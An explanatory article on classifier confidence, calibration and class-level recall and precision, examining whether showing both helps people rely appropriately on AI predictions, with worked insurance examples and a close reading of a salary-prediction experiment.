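# Showing a model's recall for each class next to its confidence: does it help people rely on the right predictions?

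## What confidence, recall and precision each tell a user

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. An insurer might use one to sort claims into fraudulent and honest, and a hospital might use one to sort scans by whether they show a tumour. Where mistakes are serious, organisations often leave the decision with a person, who accepts or overrules the classifier's prediction. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers on this arrangement. The arrangement works well when the person follows the classifier on the cases it gets right and overrules it on the cases it gets wrong. Nobody knows which cases those are when the decision is made, so the person wants some sign of how far to believe each prediction.

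That sign can be the classifier's confidence, which is a probability for the one case under review, or a class-level rate such as recall or precision, which sums up how well the model did on one class over a whole test set. Both are given as percentages, and both can be mistaken for the chance that the prediction is right. Confidence equals that chance only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Many models are not calibrated. Recall is instead the share of the cases in a class that the model labels correctly.

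### Confidence

For each case, most classifiers assign each class a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and predict the class with the highest probability. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) defines confidence as the model's predicted probability for the most likely outcome. If the model assigns probability p(c | x) to class c for case x, its confidence on x is the maximum of p(c | x) over all classes c. For example, a claim that gets 0.8 for "fraudulent" and 0.2 for "honest" is shown as fraudulent, with 80% confidence. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 50%, so 55% is close to a coin toss.

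Nothing in the way a model computes this number guarantees that it is accurate. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every value of p.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) states the calibration condition in a form that can be checked with labelled data: among all predictions made at a given confidence, the share that are correct should match that confidence. If a model makes 200 predictions at 80% confidence, 160 of them should be correct. Lai and colleagues note that some deep learning models fail this check because they are overconfident. A model can also pass on average but fail for particular classes, so Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, distinguish this condition from a stricter one, calibration within each predicted class.

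Even calibrated confidence describes a group of cases. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) illustrates this with a model that gives the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to both an easy case and a hard one. About 70% of predictions at that level are correct, but calibration alone cannot distinguish the easy case from the hard one. Zhang and colleagues made the group explicit in their experiment by telling participants that the model was correct some number of times out of 10 on individuals similar to the one on the screen. They preferred this format because earlier work had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities.

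### Recall and precision

Developers calculate class-level rates by running the finished model on a test set and counting its right and wrong predictions. The test set contains cases whose true class they know and which they kept out of the training data. Suppose an insurer tests a model on 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The model flags 60 of the fraudulent claims and 45 of the 900 honest ones.

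| | Truly fraudulent | Truly honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "fraudulent" | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Model predicts "honest" | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. Its bottom line gives the prevalence of each class, the share of all cases that truly belong to it: 10% for fraud and 90% for honest claims. Recall and precision both start from the number of correct predictions for a class and divide it by different totals. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, writes them as estimates of two conditional probabilities:

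recall of class c = correct predictions of c ÷ all cases truly in c ≈ P(predicted c | truly c)

precision of class c = correct predictions of c ÷ all predictions of c ≈ P(truly c | predicted c)

Recall therefore uses the counts in one column of the table. It is 60 out of 100, or 60%, for fraud and 855 out of 900, or 95%, for honest claims. Precision uses the counts in one row, which gives 60 out of 105, or 57%, for fraud and 855 out of 895, or about 96%, for honest claims.

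Which figure a person needs depends on what they already know. A claims adjuster looking at a flagged claim knows the prediction and wants to know whether it is right. Of the 105 flagged claims in the top row, 60 are frauds, so the chance that the flag is right is 57%, which is the precision. The head of the fraud department may instead want to know how much fraud the insurer pays out without noticing. This depends on recall, which is 60%, because the left-hand column shows that 40 of every 100 frauds are missed. The adjuster can't use recall as the chance that this flag is right, even though the two figures happen to be close in this example.

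The 40 missed frauds are all in the second row, among the claims that the model called honest. Low recall for fraud is therefore a warning about the model's "honest" predictions. An adjuster who reads "recall for fraud: 60%" beside a flag and starts to doubt the flag has applied the warning to the wrong prediction. Likewise, the model's errors on honest claims appear among its flags. Recall for honest claims is high, at 95%, but the 5% that the model gets wrong are 45 claims, which make up 43% of everything it flags. With more than two classes, recall is even harder to interpret, because the missed members of one class may be spread across several others, and a user can't tell from recall alone which ones.

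How serious such a warning is depends on prevalence. Of the 895 claims in the "honest" row only about 4.5% are frauds, because fraud was rare to begin with. Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning one conditional probability into its reverse, makes the link exact. Write r for the recall of fraud, s for the recall of honest claims and q for the prevalence of fraud. Then

precision of fraud = r × q ÷ [r × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q)].

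With the insurer's figures this is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.045), which is the 57% from the table. If r and s stay fixed and only the share of fraudulent claims changes, precision moves a long way:

| Prevalence of fraud | Recall, fraud | Recall, honest | Precision, fraud | Precision, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 95% | 20% | 99% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 57% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% | 92% | 70% |

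*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) lists as a general property that recall does not depend on prevalence, while precision rises with it. In practice, recall stays constant only if next year's frauds also resemble those in the test set, which nobody can guarantee. Still, this property gives recall an advantage for comparing models across data sets. Opitz sees why precision is attractive as a measure of how trustworthy predictions are, but objects that the score does not carry over to data with a different mix of classes. For the adjuster, that objection is a reason to compute precision on claims with the mix that the office receives, not to use recall instead.

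### One case and the whole test set

Suppose the model flags two claims as fraud, one with 97% confidence and the other with 55%. The precision for fraud is 57% in both cases, because precision is calculated for the class as a whole. Confidence is local information, which changes from case to case. Class-level rates such as precision are global information and describe the model's record over the whole test set. Lai and colleagues make roughly the same distinction when they divide the help a system can offer into information about a prediction and information about the model.

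Global information is a weak guide to single decisions. Zhang and colleagues point to repeated findings that showing people a model's high overall accuracy makes them more willing to accept its advice, but caution that it may not help them tell which predictions to trust. Confidence varies from case to case, so in theory a user can follow the model when confidence is high and rely on their own judgment when it is low. Recall and precision are more specific than overall accuracy but less specific than confidence. They can have different values for fraud flags and "honest" verdicts, but they are the same for every fraud flag.

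Precision and recall can differ greatly from overall accuracy when one class is rare. The insurer's model is right on 915 of the 1,000 claims, an accuracy of 91.5%. A program that labeled every claim honest would be 90% accurate and catch no fraud. An adjuster who saw only the model's accuracy couldn't tell that more than four in ten of its fraud flags are false.

Researchers have tested showing users a model's overall accuracy far more often than its rates for each class. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, which covers work up to 2021, the experiments that displayed a model's performance mainly displayed its accuracy. One of them added false positive rates. In a two-class problem, the false positive rate is 100% minus the recall of the other class, so the insurer's model, which has 95% recall for honest claims, flags 5% of them. The survey lists precision and recall among the displays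 that researchers had yet to study. Lai and colleagues also warn that any such figure comes from held-out data, and that the model may perform differently if real cases differ from the test cases.

### Reliance and its two errors

A display is supposed to improve reliance, the behaviour of adopting the model's prediction, whereas trust is an attitude towards the model. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) ran a salary experiment in which people saw confidence with and without class-level rates. They observe that someone may rely on a model without trusting it, simply because they lack the knowledge to decide alone. People may also agree with a model because they reached the same answer on their own.

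People rely on a model appropriately when they follow it where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong, so the aim is not simply more reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two ways people fall short of this: over-reliance, where they accept incorrect advice, and under-reliance, where they reject correct advice. An adjuster who accepted every prediction of the insurer's model would be right on 91.5% of claims and would never under-rely, but would also treat 45 honest customers as suspects and approve 40 fraudulent claims.

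To identify these errors, an experimenter has to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that covers cases where either the person or the model is right at first, but not both. Suppose the adjuster first thinks a claim is honest, and the model flags it as fraudulent. Keeping the first impression is under-reliance if the claim is fraudulent, and switching to the model's answer is over-reliance if the claim is honest. This scheme is narrower than defining over-reliance as accepting bad advice, because it leaves out cases where the person was wrong at first and the model gave the same wrong answer.

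Under-reliance and over-reliance need not be equally common. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with the help of AI systems, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the advice (under-reliance), and the advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first (over-reliance). Those are overall averages, and over-reliance rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

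Many experiments report a simpler measure called the switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the model in which the person changed to the model's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites several studies that use it, under the name "switch fraction", and treats it as a description of how much people rely on a model, while noting that it is harder to measure whether that reliance is appropriate. For example, an adjuster who disagrees with the model on 40 claims and switches to its answer on 20 has a switching rate of 50%, whether the model was right on all 20 of those claims or on none.

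The question is whether also showing a class-level rate helps people who already see a model's confidence to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Supporters argue that a class's track record lets users discount a confidence score that runs too high for that class. Opponents argue that confidence is enough, since a score calibrated within each predicted class already reflects that record and is specific to the case at hand. A narrower objection is that recall is the wrong class-level rate to show, even if another might help, because users will take it for the chance that the prediction in front of them is correct.

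## The case for adding class-level rates

A model's confidence comes from the same learned parameters as its prediction. If the model has learned a class badly, its confidence on that class may be wrong too, and the user can't tell this from the score. A class-level rate is instead measured from the model's results on a test set. Papantonis and Belle base their argument on this difference, and call the class-level rate a "global meta uncertainty estimate", meaning a figure that indicates how robust the model's confidence is.

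In their example, a model is 80% confident in a prediction, but its predictions for that class are correct only 50% of the time. They argue that someone who knows both figures understands the model more precisely than someone who knows only its confidence.

### What the second number adds

In a two-class task, this example can only describe a faulty score. Confidence there never falls below 50%, so if half the predictions of a class are correct and some of them carry 80% confidence, the average confidence for the class must be above 50%. The model therefore overstates its chances on that class, and a subtraction gives the size of the fault:

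average overstatement for class c = average confidence in predictions of c − precision of c

Suppose the insurer's model, which has 57% precision for fraud, had an average confidence of 80% in its 105 flags. If that confidence were accurate, 84 of the flags would have been correct instead of 60, so the scores are 23 points too high on average. An adjuster couldn't detect this from one score at a time, but could after learning that 57% of flags are correct and noticing that most flags have scores near 80%. Because the 23 points is an average, the adjuster still wouldn't know how much to lower the score of any one claim.

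A class-level rate can also change how a user ranks predictions of different classes. Suppose the model flags one claim as fraud with 85% confidence and calls another honest with 80% confidence. The flag has the higher confidence, but only 57% of the model's flags are correct, compared with 96% of its "honest" verdicts, so the "honest" verdict is probably the safer one to trust. This ranking matters because, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows, people make better decisions with help from a model that has more metacognitive sensitivity, the tendency to assign high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong. A class-level rate can't help an adjuster choose between two fraud flags, since it is the same for both.

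The argument also needs a reason to expect confidence to fail on one class in particular. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) separates two sources of uncertainty that help explain how this could happen. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data, as when a fraudulent claim and an honest one look the same on paper. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to learn the right pattern. Almost any classifier can express the aleatoric kind through its class probabilities, but few models capture the epistemic kind. The paper illustrates the danger with a breast cancer tool that may make more errors on young patients because its training data contain few of them.

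A rare class raises the same problem as a rare age group. A model that has seen few frauds may give a high confidence score to a type of claim it has barely learned to recognise. Its mistakes on a test set come from both sources of uncertainty, so a class-level rate can reflect some of the uncertainty that the confidence score leaves out.

Papantonis and Belle cite Bhatt and colleagues as calling for users to be shown several estimates that convey different aspects of a model's uncertainty. Their work supports that general principle, but it discusses aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, not recall or precision. They also regard calibration as a precondition for using uncertainty to make a model transparent, so a developer who followed their advice would correct the confidence scores before adding other figures. They warn that many people struggle with percentages. In a 2010 survey they cite,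 20% of German and American participants could not say whether 1%, 5% or 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Such users could also misread a second percentage. Bhatt and colleagues advise teams to test any display on the people who will use it.

Some evidence suggests that uneven performance across classes harms users. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* studied class imbalance, where some classes have far fewer examples than others, in AI advice on medical decisions. The imbalance made people's reliance on the advice less appropriate. The paper recommends balanced data sets and designs that account for both human and AI biases. This is consistent with telling users about weak classes, but the study did not test whether doing so helps.

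Supporters can also point to signs that confidence alone leaves many errors uncaught. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw blood cell images with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses to incorrect predictions. The study concludes that uncertainty estimates alone do not prevent overconfidence in a model. The sample is very small, and because every expert saw the score, the result does not show how often they would have agreed without it. The study tested an explanation of the uncertainty as a remedy and did not test class-level rates.

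*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, the confidence score beside each prediction had little influence on people's trust, while the model's stated accuracy on a test set had more. In another, showing confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with the model. These results suggest that people pay attention to a model's overall record. However, the stated accuracy covered all classes together, and a change in trust may not change what people decide.

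### How the salary experiment worked

Papantonis and Belle tested the combination directly. They recruited 112 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The number is 120 in the journal version's abstract, but 112 in its methods section and conclusion and in the preprint.

Participants had to judge whether a person earned more or less than $100,000 a year. The profiles came from the Adult data set, which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. In the original task, which Zhang and colleagues had also used, the threshold was $50,000. Papantonis and Belle doubled it because prices had roughly doubled since 1994. They showed participants each person's age, employer, education, marital status, occupation, ethnic background, gender and weekly working hours. They chose salaries because most people have some intuition about them and because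 some profiles are much harder to judge than others.

The model was a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. The researchers trained it on 80% of the records, and it was right on 82% of the rest. Lay people were much less accurate. The researchers wanted people and the model to perform about equally well, so they selected profiles on which the model was right 75% of the time.

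They also chose profiles to vary both human and model confidence. They counted model confidence of 65% or less as low and 80% or more as high, and left out predictions in between as ambiguous. Within each group, they looked for some profiles that people would find easy and some that people would find hard. This produced 56 profiles, split equally among the four combinations of high or low human and model confidence. A pilot with 15 other people confirmed that the hard profiles made people less sure. The pilot participants were right 65.6% of the time on average, and the 95% confidence interval (54.2% to 76.4%) includes the model's 75%.

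In the experiment itself, participants first judged a profile alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the model's help and gave a final answer, which could be the same or different. The help depended on which of four conditions they had been randomly given:

| Condition | Help shown after the first answer |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | The model's prediction |
| Confidence | The prediction and the model's confidence |
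| Class rates added | The prediction, the confidence and a rate for each class |
| Explanations added | All of the above, plus charts of how much each fact influenced the model |

Two sentences gave the class-level rates: the model is correct 91% of the time when it predicts "Less than 100K" and 59% of the time when it predicts "More than 100K." Papantonis and Belle call these figures recall, but the sentences describe precision. The sentences were the same for every profile, and they were the only difference between the confidence condition and the condition with class rates added. Comparing those two groups is therefore the closest available test of whether a class-level rate helps people who already see confidence.

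Participants began with 12 practice trials. After each final answer in practice, they learned what the person in the profile really earned, so they could get used to the display and see that the model made mistakes. They got no feedback in the 16 main trials, which included four profiles from each combination of human and model confidence. Two of the four people in each combination earned more than $100,000. Giving the same answer every time would therefore be right only half the time, and high earners were equally common among hard and easy profiles.

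After each main trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they had relied on the model, understood how it decided, and trusted its prediction for this person. At the end, they took a short test of their understanding of the model. Participants earned about $3, plus a 30-cent bonus if more than 12 of their 16 final answers were correct. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks.

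### Accuracy before and after the model's help

The preprint's appendix reports how often each group was right before and after seeing the model's help. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

| Condition | Before help | After help | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70.5% (64.7 to 76.7) | 77.9% (74.7 to 80.8) | 7.36 (2.45 to 11.8) |
| Confidence | 74.1% (69.8 to 79.4) | 78.5% (75 to 82.3) | 4.46 (0.44 to 7.81) |
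| Class rates added | 77.6% (73.4 to 81.6) | 79.9% (76.3 to 83.4) | 2.23 (−1.11 to 5.35) |
| Explanations added | 76.7% (73.6 to 79.9) | 78.3% (75.4 to 81) | 1.56 (−1.33 to 4.68) |

The group with class rates finished with the highest accuracy, 1.4 points above the group with confidence alone, but it gained only half as much from the model's help. If the 112 people were split evenly, each condition had 28, who together answered 448 main trials. On that basis, the confidence group went from 332 correct answers to 352, and the group with class rates went from 348 to 358. The group with class rates therefore finished six correct answers ahead, though it gained ten fewer.

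Neither difference is convincing, because the intervals overlap heavily. Papantonis and Belle report a statistically significant improvement for the confidence group but not for the group with class rates. However, the interval for the confidence group's gain begins just above zero and the interval for the other group's begins just below it, so the two true gains could easily be equal. Final accuracy hardly varied across the experiment, and even the group that saw only predictions finished within about two points of the best.

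The groups' different starting accuracies also make the comparison harder. Participants first answered each profile before seeing any help with it, yet the group with class rates was already 3.5 points ahead of the confidence group. Papantonis and Belle suggest that the groups with higher starting scores had less room to improve. That can explain part of the class-rate group's smaller gain, but probably not all of it, because its wrong answers also fell by a smaller percentage. They fell from 100 to 90 (10%), compared with 116 to 96 (17%) in the confidence group.

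The head start has two possible explanations, and each calls for a different comparison. Random assignment may have put better guessers in one group, in which case the final scores overstate the benefit of class-level rates and the gain is the fairer measure. But participants had already done 12 practice trials with their group's display and the right answers, and they kept seeing the display throughout the main trials. If the class-level rates taught people something about the task, such as which answer needed more care, some of the benefit would show up in their first answers. The gain would miss that benefit, so final accuracy would be the better measure. The experiment did not test ability before practice, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

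Breaking the gains down by how sure the person and the model were shows where the help mattered:

| Human confidence | Model confidence | Gain with confidence | Gain with class rates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 10.71 (2.67 to 17.85) | 7.14 (−2.67 to 16.96) |
| Low | Low | 8.92 (−1.78 to 17.85) | 8.92 (0.89 to 16.07) |
| High | Low | 0.89 (−5.35 to 6.25) | −1.78 (−8.92 to 4.46) |
| High | High | −2.67 (−8.03 to 2.67) | −5.35 (−10.71 to 0.89) |

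In both groups, people benefited when they were unsure and gained nothing when they were sure. Papantonis and Belle had predicted that the model would help most when people were unsure and the model's confidence was high. The confidence group gained significantly in that case, as did the groups that saw only predictions or also saw explanations. The group with class rates gained significantly only on profiles where both human and model confidence were low. The confidence group gained exactly as much on those profiles, and the two results differ only in the width of their intervals, so this is not good evidence that class-level rates help when a confidence score has little to offer.

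Papantonis and Belle conclude that people who already had the prediction and its confidence did not become more accurate when given more information. They therefore base their case for class-level rates on changes in behaviour.

### Ratings of reliance and trust

The two groups differed most clearly in how they responded to the model's confidence. In the confidence group, people rated their own reliance 9.87% higher when the model's confidence was high than when it was low (p < 0.001). In the group that also saw class rates, the difference was only 1.41% and not significant. Trust was also 6.34% higher for high-confidence predictions in the confidence group (p = 0.035), compared with a non-significant 2.1% in the group that also saw class rates.

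The journal version gives larger percentages for the confidence group than the preprint does, 19.44% for reliance and 9.58% for trust. The test statistics are identical in both, so the difference probably comes from a different calculation on the same data.

Papantonis and Belle suggest that people follow a confidence score shown on its own because they can't judge how robust it is. They think people who also see the class-level rates learn that a high-confidence prediction may still be wrong, and so give a high score less weight. Consistent with this account, average ratings of reliance and trust did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so the class-level rates do not seem to have put people off the model in general.

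The same ratings could also mean that the two extra sentences drew attention away from the confidence score. If the model's high-confidence predictions were right more often than its low-confidence ones, people who stopped distinguishing between them were ignoring useful information. Participants who were given explanations also saw the class-level rates, yet their trust was 8.37% higher for high-confidence predictions, so the rates did not always weaken the link between confidence and trust. Papantonis and Belle suggest that seeing plausible reasons for a prediction led these participants to overlook the poor record of its class. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

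The reported ratings are also hard to use as support for the robustness argument, because they average over both predictions. The argument recommends discounting a high confidence score when the model predicts "More than 100K", where it was right 59% of the time, and accepting a high score when it predicts "Less than 100K", where it was right 91% of the time. A rise in the ratings for one prediction could therefore cancel out a fall for the other. The figures on switching are separated by prediction.

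### Switching to the model's answer

When people were unsure and disagreed with a prediction the model made with high confidence, those who saw confidence alone switched to the model's answer about equally often whether it was "Less than 100K" (60% of the time) or "More than 100K" (57%). Those who also saw class rates switched to "Less than 100K" 89% of the time and to "More than 100K" only 41% of the time.

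| Model's prediction | Switching rate with confidence | Switching rate with class rates added |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 100K | 60% | 89% |
| More than 100K | 57% | 41% |

People followed the model more readily where its record was good and less readily where it was poor, as the robustness argument predicts. A similar split appeared when human and model confidence were both high and when both were low. But the two groups behaved alike when people were sure and the model's confidence was low. Papantonis and Belle suggest this was probably because people followed their own intuition.

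The paper presents the pattern as a good illustration of what class-level rates add to confidence, and as consistent with its hypothesis. That hypothesis was only that showing people information about the whole model, as well as about one prediction, would change what they do, not that they would make better decisions. The paper also calls for more studies to confirm the effect.

Their caution is justified, since few trials began with a disagreement. The group with class rates disagreed with the model about 142 times, and the analysis divides those trials among eight combinations of human confidence, model confidence and predicted answer. The preprint states that "our tests fail to detect significant differences" in switching, and offers a qualitative analysis because the patterns looked informative. The journal version omits that sentence and presents the qualitative approach as a choice,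 arguing that switches are rare but important decisions that are easier to understand by examining their circumstances than by counting them. The evidence is the same in both versions and does not rule out chance.

The journal version also reports how often people were right after they switched:

| Condition | Switching rate, all disagreements | Correct after switching | Correct switches (calculated) |
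|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 50% | 70.37% | 57 of 81 |
| Confidence | 37% | 67.24% | 39 of 58 |
| Class rates added | 45% | 57.81% | 37 of 64 |
| Explanations added | 34% | 58.53% | 24 of 41 |

The last column assumes 28 people in each condition. With only two possible answers, every switch either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so the gain in accuracy should equal the correct switches minus the incorrect ones. For the confidence group that is 39 minus 19, or 20 answers, and for the group with class rates it is 37 minus 27, or 10. Both match the gains in the preprint's appendix, as do the figures for the other two groups. (The preprint's main text says that switching raised the confidence group's accuracy by 25% on the trials concerned. The journal's figure implies about 34 points, which is also what the appendix supports.)

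Switching improved accuracy in every condition, as Papantonis and Belle point out, but switches were correct least often among people who saw class-level rates. They switched six more times than the confidence group but made two fewer correct switches. A success rate of 50% would leave accuracy unchanged, so 58% is only a modest improvement.

The head start accounts for part of this gap. A group that begins with more correct answers has fewer mistakes for the model to correct, so the model is less likely to be right when the two disagree. If the model was right on 75% of the main trials in every condition, it was right in about 51% of its disagreements with the confidence group and about 46% of those with the group that saw class rates. Switching at random would therefore have produced success rates about five points apart. The actual difference was just over nine points, so the head start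 explains roughly half of it. With around 60 switches in each group, the rest is small enough to be chance.

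## The case for showing confidence alone

Opponents of showing class-level rates think that the developer, not the user, should lower confidence scores that are too high. Anyone who can calculate the precision of a class must already have labelled predictions for it, and can use them to correct the scores before a user sees them. They argue that after this correction, precision gives the user no further information about the case on the screen.

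### Why precision adds nothing to a good score

The argument needs scores that are calibrated within each predicted class, the stricter condition that Resin and colleagues distinguish from calibration on average. In symbols:

P(prediction is correct | predicted class = c, confidence = p) = p, for every class c and every value of p.

Under this condition, 80% of the fraud flags with 80% confidence are frauds, and 80% of the "honest" verdicts with 80% confidence are honest.

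One way to calculate a class's precision is to sort its predictions by confidence, find the share that is correct at each level, and average those shares, giving more weight to levels with more predictions. But if the score is calibrated within the class, the share correct at each level is just the level itself. Therefore

precision of class c = average confidence in predictions of c.

Suppose a model predicts a class 200 times, 100 times with 95% confidence and 100 times with 55%. If the scores are calibrated within the class, 95 of the first hundred and 55 of the second are correct. That makes 150 out of 200, so precision is 75%, which is also the average of 95% and 55%.

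When a user looks at one of the 95% predictions, it has a 95% chance of being correct. The precision of 75% is lower only because it includes the other hundred predictions, and the user already knows that this prediction isn't one of them. Recall can't change that chance, and neither can any other figure that is the same for every prediction of the class, because the condition already accounts for the class.

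All this assumes the user knows that the score is calibrated in this way. A user who doesn't know could reasonably treat precision as a clue to whether the score is sound, but the clue is unreliable. If the model in the example were right 75% of the time at both confidence levels, its average confidence would still match its precision, even though 95% would be 20 points too high and 55% would be 20 points too low. A developer could also tell users directly how well calibrated the score is.

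### Scores that are right on average and wrong for each class

Many developers check calibration only on average, and a score can pass that check while being wrong for every class. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with 80% confidence:

| Prediction | Number | Confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 800 | 80% | 688 | 86% |
| "Yes" | 200 | 80% | 112 | 56% |
| Total | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 80% |

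Every user sees either a "no" or a "yes", and the 80% score is 6 points too low for "no" and 24 points too high for "yes". These errors don't show in the bottom row, which looks perfect.

In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) distinguish "confidence calibration", the property that the bottom row satisfies, from "top-label calibration", which is calibration within each predicted class. The top label is the class that the model predicts. They argue for top-label calibration, the stricter property, using the example of a patient for whom a model predicts disease D with 60% confidence. If the model has confidence calibration, the patient knows that 60% of the people who received a 60% prediction of any disease had the disease predicted for them. But the patient wants to know what percentage of the people with a 60% prediction of D had D.

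In their example, which is more extreme than the table above, a model gives 60% confidence to every prediction, half of them of one disease and half of another. It is right 20% of the time when it predicts the first disease and always right when it predicts the second, or 60% of the time overall. Developers usually measure such faults by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. This model's error is zero if all predictions are pooled and 40 points if the gap is measured separately for each predicted class. For the 1,000 predictions in the table, the same two calculations give zero and 9.6 points.

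Gupta and Ramdas also looked for the gap in a real model, a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Among predictions with 50% to 60% confidence, the average confidence of 54.5% almost matched the share correct. Yet the model was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one of the classes, and about 90% when it predicted another. But nearly 92% of the model's predictions had at least 90% confidence, and among these the overall error in confidence was about 1 point, rising to about 5 points for one class. Across four network designs, the error measured by class was often two or three times the pooled error.

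With only two classes, a developer can avoid the problem by calibrating the probability of one named class, such as "yes", instead of the confidence in whichever class the model predicts. A "yes" with 80% confidence then has a score of 80%, while a "no" with 80% confidence has a score of 20%. Because the two kinds of prediction never share a score, the developer can't pool them by mistake. The problem arises when someone pools predictions of different classes by confidence, as is common with three or more classes.

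### Correcting the score by class

Developers can correct the scores in the table by measuring, separately for "yes" and "no" predictions, how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and showing that figure instead of the original score. The user then sees a single number, 86% beside a "no" or 56% beside a "yes". Showing the class's precision next to the original 80% would give the user two percentages for the chance that the prediction is right, and one of them would be wrong.

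Gupta and Ramdas carry out the correction with histogram binning, which groups predictions with similar scores and replaces each score with the share of predictions in its group that were correct. Their version first separates predictions by predicted class. They compare it with temperature scaling, a popular method that adjusts every prediction's scores with the same number, regardless of class. When they measured error by class, binning usually left less than temperature scaling did. They also prove a calibration guarantee that holds for any data distribution, provided that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

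The correction does need enough labelled predictions of each class. The class-level rate can be estimated from fewer, an advantage that the redundancy argument leaves out. The insurer's model made only 105 fraud flags in its test. If they were spread evenly over five ranges of confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, each range would have 21 flags, and the share correct in each would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The precision of all 105 flags is uncertain by only about 9 points. For a rare class, a developer may be able to estimate overall precision fairly well but barely be able to estimate it at each level of confidence.

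Even so, the developer doesn't have to show the rate. A simpler correction would be to lower all the fraud scores by the same amount so that their average matches the precision. This would use exactly the information in the class-level rate and spare the user the arithmetic, but it assumes that the scores are equally inflated at every level. Like precision, either correction can go out of date if fraud becomes rarer, so the developer has to repeat it with newer claims.

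### What a redundant rate can cost

Showing an unnecessary number can do harm because users may act on it. In the earlier example, a class has 100 predictions at 95% confidence, 100 at 55% and a precision of 75%. A user who adjusts for the precision by moving each score halfway towards it would lower the 95% to 85% and raise the 55% to 65%.

Suppose this user, working alone, would be right 90% of the time on the cases where the model is 95% confident. The user would do better to follow the model, which gets 95 of every 100 such cases right. A user who thinks the model's chance is only 85% will decide alone and get 90 right. This is under-reliance, and it affects the predictions most worth following. The opposite error can occur in the other half of the class. If the user would be right 60% of the time on the cases where the model is 55% confident, but reads that confidence as 65%, they will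 follow the model and get five fewer of every 100 cases right.

The salary experiment is consistent with this worry, since people who saw class-level rates as well as confidence reported relying on high-confidence predictions hardly more than on low-confidence ones. Whether that made their decisions worse depends on how reliable the confidence scores were for each class.

### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

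The redundancy argument concerns what a confidence score contains, not whether people can use it. Several experiments have tested whether people can use confidence scores by showing them to some participants and withholding them from others. None of the experiments described here also showed class-level rates, so they provide evidence on whether confidence is useful, but not on whether it is better alone.

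Zhang and colleagues ran one of the earliest studies of showing confidence, with 72 people who judged whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers checked that the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. They chose each participant's 40 profiles evenly across the range of confidence, so uncertain predictions were more common than usual. Half the participants saw the model's confidence and half did not. In each group, half had to decide whether to use the model's answer without seeing it.

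People used the model's answer significantly more often when they could see that its confidence was above 80%. Below that level, seeing the score made little difference. People who couldn't see the score used the model about equally often at every confidence level. However, final accuracy was no higher when people saw the score than when they didn't.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people and the model finding the same cases hard. The model was right on 75% of the profiles and people alone on 65%. People did worse than the model even where its confidence was low, so overruling it there did not help. Where its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already, which left few mistakes to correct. Part of the overlap came from the design, because the researchers had helped participants by showing them statistics from the model's training data. The researchers also tried to give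 some people an advantage by telling them their profiles included marital status, which the model could not see, but this made no clear difference. With nine people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could also have missed a small gain.

A larger experiment did find a gain in accuracy. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) recruited 445 people to judge incomes, credit risks or students' results. One group worked alone, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy a great deal. Adding the uncertainty improved it slightly more, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Few people beat the model in either group, with 2 of 150 doing so when they saw only the prediction and 7 of 148 when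 they also saw the uncertainty.

An organisation could not simply deploy the uncertainty estimates used in that experiment. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, recorded how the model's probabilities varied, and used the true answers to check the quality of the result. They stress that the method is for experiments only. Their check also does not establish calibration, which would mean that predictions at 80% are right 80% of the time. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and what happened, calculated for one case at a time. That score is almost certain to be low when the model is right and high when it is wrong, whether or not the model is calibrated.

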